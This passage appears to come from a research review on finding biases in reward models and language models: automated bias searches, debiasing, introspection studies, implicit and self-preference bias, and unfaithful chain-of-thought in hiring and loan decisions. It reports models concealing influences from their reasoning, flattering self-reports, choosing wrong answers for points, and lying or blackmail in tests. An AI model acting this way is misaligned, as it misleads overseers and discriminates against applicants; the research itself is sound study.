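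Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. However, part of the effect also appeared in models that had not been specially prepared. When they trained two ordinary models with reward models built on the biased preference data, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

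### Searching a reward model for unnamed biases

The counterfactual tests so far began with a feature that somebody had chosen. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the choice. They use the word "bias" more narrowly than usual, for a preference that is also undesirable, and they define it with two measurements of an attribute A:

R(A) = average of [reward with A − reward without A]

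J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge model prefers the answer with A

Both R(A) and J(A) are averages over counterfactual pairs, and a tie counts as half a win. The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, so that it raises the reward model's score on average but the judge more often picks the response without it. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reward model under test was Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

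The search works by trial and variation. For each of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or questions about political figures, six open models answer a set of invented user prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A language model studies the scored answers and proposes attributes that are more common among the high-scoring answers. The researchers don't tell the language model that it is looking for reward-model biases, because it might then just list the well-known ones.

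In each of five rounds, another language model rewrites answers to add each attribute, changing as little else as possible. The system measures R(A) and then J(A), drops the weakest attributes, and keeps those that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model then proposes four variations on each survivor for the next round. At the end, the researchers test the remaining attributes on new prompts, using rewriting models from three different companies so that the result cannot come from one model's way of rewriting. They also remove duplicates and attributes they do not consider undesirable. The search requires only black-box access to the reward model and the judge.

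This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 met both parts of the definition with statistical significance. The other seven failed for various reasons. For example, ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the reward, but the judge did not favor answers with or without it.

One confirmed bias favored answers with three spaces between words instead of one. On questions about politics, the extra spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that the answer with extra spaces is preferred, but the judge chose it in only 2% of pairs.

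The search found this unexpected bias indirectly. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, which led the language model to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. The reward model penalized such errors, with an R(A) of −0.40, and penalized the next variation, repeated words, even more. The variation after that, extra spacing between words, scored +0.91 and led to triple spacing. None of the answers the researchers checked had triple spacing before rewriting, so a search that only compared existing answers could not have found the bias.

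The bias also varied by topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spacing on all 20 topics, it clearly raised the reward on 11 and clearly lowered it on seven. The average effect ranged from +2.37 for users who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed to −3.68 for requests to draft a workplace email, so an auditor who tested only emails would have reported the opposite preference.

Chatbots may never pick up triple spacing, because reinforcement learning can't reward it if the model never writes that way. The search also found a bias that is more likely to matter. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested invented details in general, which raised the reward by 2.5 points, although the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. Language models already invent facts, so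 optimising for this reward could reinforce the habit.

### When the judge shares the bias

Under this definition, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments determine which biases count as undesirable. Developers train judge models on human preferences too, often with similar data, so the judge may have the same biases as the reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people as well, and they publish examples so that readers can check. They therefore expect the choice of judge to matter little, as long as the judge is capable and aligned with human values.

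This is a good answer to the worry that the search might report harmless preferences as biases, at least for triple spacing. It is less convincing for some of the other confirmed cases. For example, some users would welcome short explanations of technical terms in brackets, and some believers in a conspiracy theory would welcome the suggestion that they could talk to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress.

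The reply does not address the biases that the search misses. If the reward model and the judge both favor an attribute, J(A) is above 0.5 and the system discards it, so the published examples can never include a shared bias. The researchers did test how often the search's first step misses biases, by planting artificial preferences for features such as bulleted lists. But they also set up the comparison model to disfavor each planted feature, so the test did not cover shared biases.

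*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides direct evidence that judge models share at least one important bias. Three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A search that relied on those judges would tend to miss sycophancy. They were older models, though (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reject one form of flattery in the search by Wang and colleagues. It preferred answers that told believers in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism in only 9–36% of pairs, depending on the rewriter. The objection therefore holds for missed biases, but nobody has measured how many there are. Asking people to judge a sample of the attributes that the judge model approves would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

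A newer search method has the same problem. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and, separately, removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even the best version's explanations passed both tests less than half the time. From 50 pairs of answers, the method identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for polished wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 helped decide which preferences had nothing to do with quality, so the standard for judging them again came partly from a language model.

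Researchers can do without a judge model where an independent standard exists. For factual and mathematical questions, they can use the correct answers. For opinions, they can use surveys, as Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did with seven open reward models. Elle gave each model survey questions with fixed options, scored every option and converted the scores into shares:

share of option c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all options c′

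Here q is the question. Elle compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups in surveys by the Pew Research Center. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across models. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also found that some models rewarded stereotypes. Comparing reward models with surveys can't settle whose opinions their scores should resemble.

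### Which biases have resisted repair

Researchers can often reduce a bias when they know what to look for. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where raters had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data picked the best answer in 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the corrected data raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other questions.

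Another approach is to add new examples to the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote rejected answers to include an unwanted feature and still labelled them as rejected, so that the reward model learned that the feature does not make an answer better. On average, the reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement in vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new examples made them favour such answers even less.

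He and colleagues used similar examples to correct the preferences their method had found. One older reward model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The targeted examples added little for the strongest model in the study, which rose from 76.9% to 78.0% with them and to 77.6% with the same amount of ordinary preference data.

Some methods edit the reward model without retraining it. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that such methods usually need someone to specify the bias in advance. It chooses corrections to suit each new dataset, but only for attributes its designers listed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise targets five features of style, such as length and the number of paragraphs, so neither method helps against a bias that nobody has thought of.

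A bias is also hard to remove when it is correlated with quality. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading cues. With two of them, the keyword appeared in only 59% and 67% of the trained model's answers, but the model beat its starting version only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the model won more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the keyword. Five rounds of fresh preference data eventually slowed the spread of the keyword, but also slowed the improvement in quality.

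*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of which biases are easy to fix and which are hard. It tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, mostly on questions with known answers, so it did not need a judge model to determine which answer was right.

To test for length bias, the researchers compared an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones, one concise and one padded to about 480 words. An older model showed the familiar bias towards long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also penalised uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The order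 of the options in a question also affected scores.

The researchers tried one simple repair on all of these. They collected the reward model's final activations, h, for examples with and without the unwanted feature. Subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score:

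h_new = h − (p · h) p

Because p has length 1, p · h_new is zero, so the score can no longer depend on how far an answer lies along that direction. The repair requires white-box access but little data and no retraining. It reduced the length bias and the bias against uncertainty, and in three of the five models it also reduced the effect of answer order. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction lowered the rewards of long answers in the older model and slightly raised them in newer models that had overcorrected for length.

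Two biases were harder to correct. One is a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. They argue that a single correction is unlikely to work, because style is hard to separate from content and the effect varies with the prompt.

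The other bias is sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement did not solve the problem, because users are often right. It could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

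## Experiments that ask models about their own biases

Asking a model about its biases would be far simpler than searching preference data or probing a reward model, which take time, money and access. A self-report is what a model says when asked about its own behaviour or preferences. Chatbots give self-reports readily, but it is harder to establish whether a report is evidence about the particular model that gives it. The experiments seem at first to conflict. Some fine-tuned models have described habits that nobody had told them about, while models in ordinary use have predicted their own behaviour little better than chance.

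### The human precedent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

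Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind such judgements, and instead explain them using a shared theory of what usually makes someone prefer one thing to another. Part of their evidence was that people who had only heard a description of an experiment explained the participants' behaviour in much the same way as the participants did. If an outsider can give the same explanation as a participant, the participant's explanation is not evidence of inside knowledge, even when it is correct.

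### A test for privileged self-knowledge

The comparison with observers also works for AI. A model has privileged self-knowledge if its self-reports predict its behaviour better than someone else could with the same information. Suppose a chatbot reports that it sometimes abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The report is probably true, but the same is true of most chatbots, and any model trained on text about chatbots could have produced it.

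In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word "introspection" for accurate reports that are also grounded, meaning that the report arises from the process it describes. A model could learn to favour cheap hotels from one set of examples and learn to say that it favours them from unrelated text. Its report would be accurate but not grounded, so it would stay the same if the preference changed.

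### Models that described what they had learned

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour that the training data never described. In one dataset, the target answer was always to choose a gamble over a safe option. When the researchers asked the resulting model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold", while a copy trained on cautious choices described itself as cautious. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

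The comparison between copies makes this good evidence. Both started with the same general knowledge of AI, so that knowledge cannot explain why they described themselves differently.

Atkinson and colleagues used a stricter design, which Plunkett and others had introduced. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of object. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about washing machines. Each object had five attributes, such as noise and price, and its value to the character was

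U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Here each x is an attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and each p is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained open models to choose between two objects as the character would, using data that contained the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model could not have worked out the answer from common sense, because the weights were random and a character might well prefer a noisy washing machine.

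The researchers then worked out which weights best explained the model's choices and compared them with the weights it reported. In an early copy of Qwen3-32B, the weights behind its choices correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82) but weakly with the reported ones (0.25). In a later copy, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

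The early copy is worrying for anyone looking for bias because it had a measurable preference but described it poorly when asked. Models of five sizes learned the choices about equally well, but only the largest began to report them accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, which remains unexplained. In a second family, Google's Gemma 4, the 31-billion-parameter model reported accurately without the delay.

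How well a model reports a preference also seems to depend on where in the network the preference is stored. A 14-billion-parameter model reported the preference poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can use a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network.

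The researchers looked for grounding directly by making 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each component of the fine-tuning contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. An auditor with white-box access could in principle use this method to assess reports that nobody can check against behaviour. For now, the two groups' scores overlap too much to judge a single model, and the method has worked only on simple preferences added by LoRA.

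### Questions that leave the self out

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied tendencies that models already had. They tested 12 model entries from six companies: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured how these models behave:

- demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions
- accuracy on factual questions
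- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer insists
- handing that customer over to a human
- harmful acts, such as blackmail, in fictional workplaces

Each evaluation covers many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The researchers described the situation and asked the model how many times out of 100 it would do this. They correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across conditions. The score is 1 if the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the measured ones, and 0 if the model always gives the same number.

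The controls kept the question but changed who it was about or who answered it. One replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general". For another, the researchers used other models' answers about themselves to predict the behaviour of the model under test. For a third, they gave the tested model's measured record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4. They also averaged the other models' measured behaviour, which required no questions.

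| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Model on itself, with its own past results | +0.19 | −0.16 |
| Outside analyst, with the same past results | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| Model on itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.26 |
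| Model on AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact items | +0.35 | +0.29 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | +0.31 |

The averages cover all nine evaluations, except for the two rows based on past results, which cover eight.

Self-reports were almost useless when models saw only a description. Showing them the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Asking the same question about AI agents in general gave a slightly higher correlation, but the difference is within the margin of error. The larger gap between the first two rows depends on wording, and it disappeared in a preliminary test when the researchers also removed "you" from the description of the situation.

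Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. A model that knows itself should have a clear advantage on its own behaviour:

advantage = r(own answers, own behaviour) − average r(own answers, another model's behaviour)

With the exact items, the difference was 0.02 (0.27 − 0.25), so the answers described the other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

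Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike. They nearly do on factual questions, since they score poorly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to a model. For demographic bias, the researchers' rough estimate is about three quarters, so a self-aware model would have many biases of its own to report.

The demographic test uses 70 decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and parole. It measures the gap between how often a model decides in favour of a given kind of applicant and how often it does so for a 40-year-old white man. When models predicted their own gaps from a description, their predictions correlated with the measured gaps at −0.11, slightly worse than no prediction at all. Someone who asked a model which applicants it favours, and in which kinds of decision, would have learned nothing reliable. The correlation is based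 on only seven of the 12 entries, because the other five had gaps too noisy to score.

The demographic results contain one hint of self-knowledge. When the models were shown the exact items, their self-predictions added some information beyond the average behaviour of the other models, with a partial correlation of +0.15. That information could come from self-knowledge or from a model reading the items in a way that the average of the others doesn't capture, and the test cannot separate the two.

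Models' reports about themselves differed from their reports about AI in general only in being more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points below when they saw the exact items. On factual questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher estimates for themselves. Their estimates of demographic bias showed no such tilt, perhaps because a gap in one direction is no more flattering than a gap in the other. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the correlations, whose main claims they had fixed in advance.

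Asking more explicitly could make the denial worse. In a preliminary test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated that it chose wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average. When the question stated that this behaviour was being measured, the estimate fell to zero. The researchers also got no useful signal from a technique used in surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones.

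More capable models were no better at describing themselves when they worked from a description rather than the exact items. The difference between the frontier models and the smaller ones was +0.02, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a modest improvement. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour from the exact items, but it helped them at least as much with the question about AI agents in general.

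One limitation of the study is that models may behave differently when they recognise a public test. Another is that the correlation measures only whether a model can identify in which subjects its rate is higher or lower. A model that correctly reported being unusually sycophantic overall, but could not identify in which subjects, would not score higher for that report.

### Why these findings can all be true

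Betley and colleagues asked their gambling model only about its risk-taking, a trait that every training example had taught it. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how habits they had picked up incidentally vary between situations, so a model could pass the first test and still fail the second.

Atkinson's results suggest a further reason. Models learned to make the choices first and to report on them accurately much later, and only large models did the latter, after sustained training on one task. Models never get such training for many ordinary biases. A language model that picks up a bias from sparse evidence, as Zhang and colleagues' reward model did, may learn to act on it long before it can describe it, if it ever can.

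The random weights also matter because a model can't guess them from common sense. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest of Atkinson's models described their preferences better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports: most people want a quiet washing machine, and a model that assumes so will choose quiet machines and say that it does. Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of accuracy in models' accounts of themselves. Common sense is similarly unlikely to help a model report the unexpected biases that a developer is looking for.

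Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into models. One method taught a model to predict features of its next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a model's next response is already forming in its activations, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. A general self-report describes a rate across hundreds of situations, which is not present in any single calculation. Atkinson's characters would fit this account, since a model must use the weights every time it chooses, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

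In a second method, researchers trained models on their own measured rates of answering "yes" to various kinds of question. Self-reports of demographic bias then improved in all four models tested, even after the researchers subtracted the part of the gain that came from behaviour becoming more typical. Self-reports on sycophancy and factual knowledge did not consistently improve. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could partly be describing an earlier version of itself.

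A model's report of its own bias gives developers a hypothesis to test by measurement. They can easily put the same question to several other models and ask each of them about AI in general. If the answers agree, they probably reflect text about AI in the models' training data. An unusual answer is worth testing with counterfactual pairs, but a reassuring answer doesn't make that test unnecessary.

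### What models profess and how they treat people

Other studies compare what models say about social groups with how they treat members of those groups. These studies mostly ask models about their attitudes rather than directly about bias, but people often rely on a model's stated attitudes to judge whether it is fair.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how 12 models, now several generations old, described African Americans when asked about them directly with how they described writers of African American English. For the second test, they showed each model a text in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what its writer was like, without mentioning race. In one part of the study, the texts were pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy" and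 one that began "I am so happy".

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with positive words such as "brilliant", but associated writers of African American English most strongly with negative words such as "lazy". The dialect also affected decisions in hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect.

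The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, a predecessor trained without human feedback, and found that feedback had improved what the model said about African Americans but not its response to the dialect. They rated the models' strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For African Americans by name, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For writers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant difference. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

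Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for many other groups. A version of their study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. On a standard test with questions such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it an indirect task, modelled on the tests psychologists use to measure automatic associations. The model received a list of words and had to write one of two names or groups after each. The score is

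bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in the sciences. This answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no stereotyping and 1 is the maximum. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

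The researchers also found bias in GPT-4's decisions. GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, but when it had to choose whether a man or a woman would run a workshop on management and which would run one on weddings, it tended to give management to the man. It discriminated less when asked about one person at a time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it largely failed to find any.

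A model can do better with a different prompt. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked a follow-up question similar to the paper's title. This is useful if a user asks, but it does not require self-knowledge, because the associations were already in the conversation and another model could have criticised the same list.

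Newer work has found the same kind of gap. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before an answer can reduce such associations, though not in every case. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision.

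Word associations are weaker evidence of bias than decisions are. The task almost requires the model to produce a pattern, and a model that has learned a stereotype may reproduce it there without acting on it elsewhere. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word-association scores predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the score. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced the second. Other researchers found that GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when selecting candidates for those jobs.

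### A bias that depends on who the model thinks it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used the word task to test whether models favour themselves. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly paired good words with their own name and bad words with a competitor's. Between 87% and 98% of the pairings favoured the model's own name, where 50% would be neutral.

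When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the programmers' interface (API), the preference disappeared, with figures of 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. This was probably because the website gives GPT-4o a standing instruction that it is ChatGPT, and the API does not. Without this instruction, the model did not reliably identify itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

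The preference returned, at over 90%, when one added sentence told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT. When told it was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o gave almost all the good words to that competitor instead. It even favored an invented model, Kingo, when told it was Kingo.

The identity a model was assigned also affected its advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate security software and medical chatbots built on different models, and job candidates who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they were consistent. The ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated half of these experiments and told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%.

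They take the failure of that instruction as evidence that the models were not just role-playing. This is not conclusive, since a model could keep role-playing as ChatGPT while believing its answers were neutral. Either way, a tester who used the API without a system prompt would have found no self-preference in GPT-4o, while people using the website were talking to a version with a very strong one.

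## Experiments that compare models' stated reasons with their decisions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems like better evidence than models' general descriptions of themselves, because it concerns one decision and the model writes it while making that decision. If a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's religion, a reviewer might expect the reasoning to mention religion. Reading the reasoning also takes little effort, and another model can do most of it.

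The method works only if the reasoning includes whatever influenced the decision. Researchers test this with counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in one feature. When the decision changes between the two, they check whether the reasoning cites that feature.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning they gave did not mention the cues and used evidence selectively to support the suggested answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), later work found models that denied seeing a hint they had used.

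Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test on three small models. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, always different from the model's original answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. In at least 80% of these cases, the reasoning did not mention the hint.

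Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete without being false, since any short explanation has to leave something out. To test this, they sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model after 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts barely raised it.

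This is a fair defence against the charge that models misrepresent how they reach their answers, but it is less helpful for finding bias, because a reviewer cannot act on an influence that the reasoning leaves out, for whatever reason. Sampling more responses is an easy extra check, but the reviewer would still have to know which of the many factors mentioned affected the answer.

### Hiring decisions

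Artificial hints, such as a professor's opinion, are convenient for testing but unlikely to appear in a job application. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested a more realistic influence in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real CVs to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate.

When a simple prompt told the model not to discriminate, the differences between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, even with the same instructions against discrimination. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's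 description of its culture mentioned diversity, which might have explained this, but the bias persisted when the researchers removed those words.

The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the demographic signal, and in none of them did its reasoning acknowledge race or gender. With a sample of this size, the model might still mention either one in up to about 5% of such cases, but a reviewer could not count on it.

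Removing names from the CVs did not eliminate the bias. When the researchers added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown, some models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than race, so this alone doesn't prove that the models had inferred race. Better evidence came from changing the models' internal activations. Using a separate dataset, the researchers found directions that correspond to race and gender, and moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. This also reduced the college effect, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. The method requires access to the model's internals, but it can give evidence of an influence that the reasoning never mentions.

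### A search for unverbalised biases

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice and gave the problem its name. By their definition, a feature is an unverbalised bias if it passes two tests:

1. Among pairs of inputs that differ in the feature, significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other.
2. The model's reasoning cites the feature as a justification in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. A citation in the reasoning for either version counts.

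They applied the definition to seven models, using 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The hiring data came from Karvonen and Marks, and the other two datasets were synthetic.

For each task, the system sorts the inputs into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 examples and proposes features that might affect a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. It has no access to the tested model's decisions. After the system removed duplicates and features that it could not change cleanly, 90 candidates remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

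The system drops any candidate feature that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. It then writes the paired inputs, collects decisions in batches, and applies the 30% limit again to the flipped pairs. The exact threshold matters less because models tended to cite a feature either often or hardly ever. The rate was between 20% and 40% in only 8% of the cases tested on flipped pairs.

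Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the reasoning cited a feature. On 100 samples, its answers matched the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time. Most of its errors were reports of a citation where the humans found none, so the search is more likely to discard a real unverbalised bias than to report a false one. In a trial, the system found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had told a model to hide.

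The search produced 52 positive results, but some of them concern the same bias. For example, six of the candidate biases in hiring were different ways of testing gender. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Task | Version the model favoured | Difference in approval (percentage points) | How often the reasoning cited the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
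| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Formal language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Loans | English without errors | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Knowledge of Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In one pair of applications from the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either case.

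In one pair from the ethnicity test, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564, an oddity of the synthetic data. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing the same figure as a strong income. A reviewer who read only one of the responses would probably have found it reasonable.

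In the three main tasks, all the effects of race, religion and gender favoured women or minority applicants. The effects of language favoured formal and correct English, so an immigrant might gain from a minority-sounding name but lose from grammatical mistakes. The pattern also varies with the task and the model. In a further test on loans, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Muslim applicants over Jewish ones by 5.7 points. Gemma 2 9B showed no significant demographic bias on loans, although earlier researchers had found strong biases when they tested it on debates and requests for career advice.

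xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the only model with no unverbalised bias in admissions, but this doesn't show that it was unbiased. Its responses openly speculated about applicants' backgrounds, and 67.5% of its ordinary responses discussed one race-related feature, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that both models have the same bias and that Grok's responses merely mention it. That is plausible, but the system had dropped this feature for Grok before measuring its effect, so the data don't establish it.

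Grok's loan decisions also show that it is unclear what counts as a citation. Its explanations sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. The researchers' formal definition counts such a dismissal as a citation, but elsewhere they list it as an error of the filter. Not counting dismissals seems better, because a model's explanation can describe religion as irrelevant even when religion influenced the decision.

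A simple instruction can also stop a model from mentioning an influence on its answers in its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican, which raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 32 points. This identity was mentioned in its reasoning 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the identity, the mentions fell to zero and the effect on its answers was 39 points.

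### How many flipped decisions are enough

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 910 pairs, the model gives both versions the same decision. In 60 pairs it approves only the first version, and in 30 it approves only the second. The approval rates differ by 3 percentage points.

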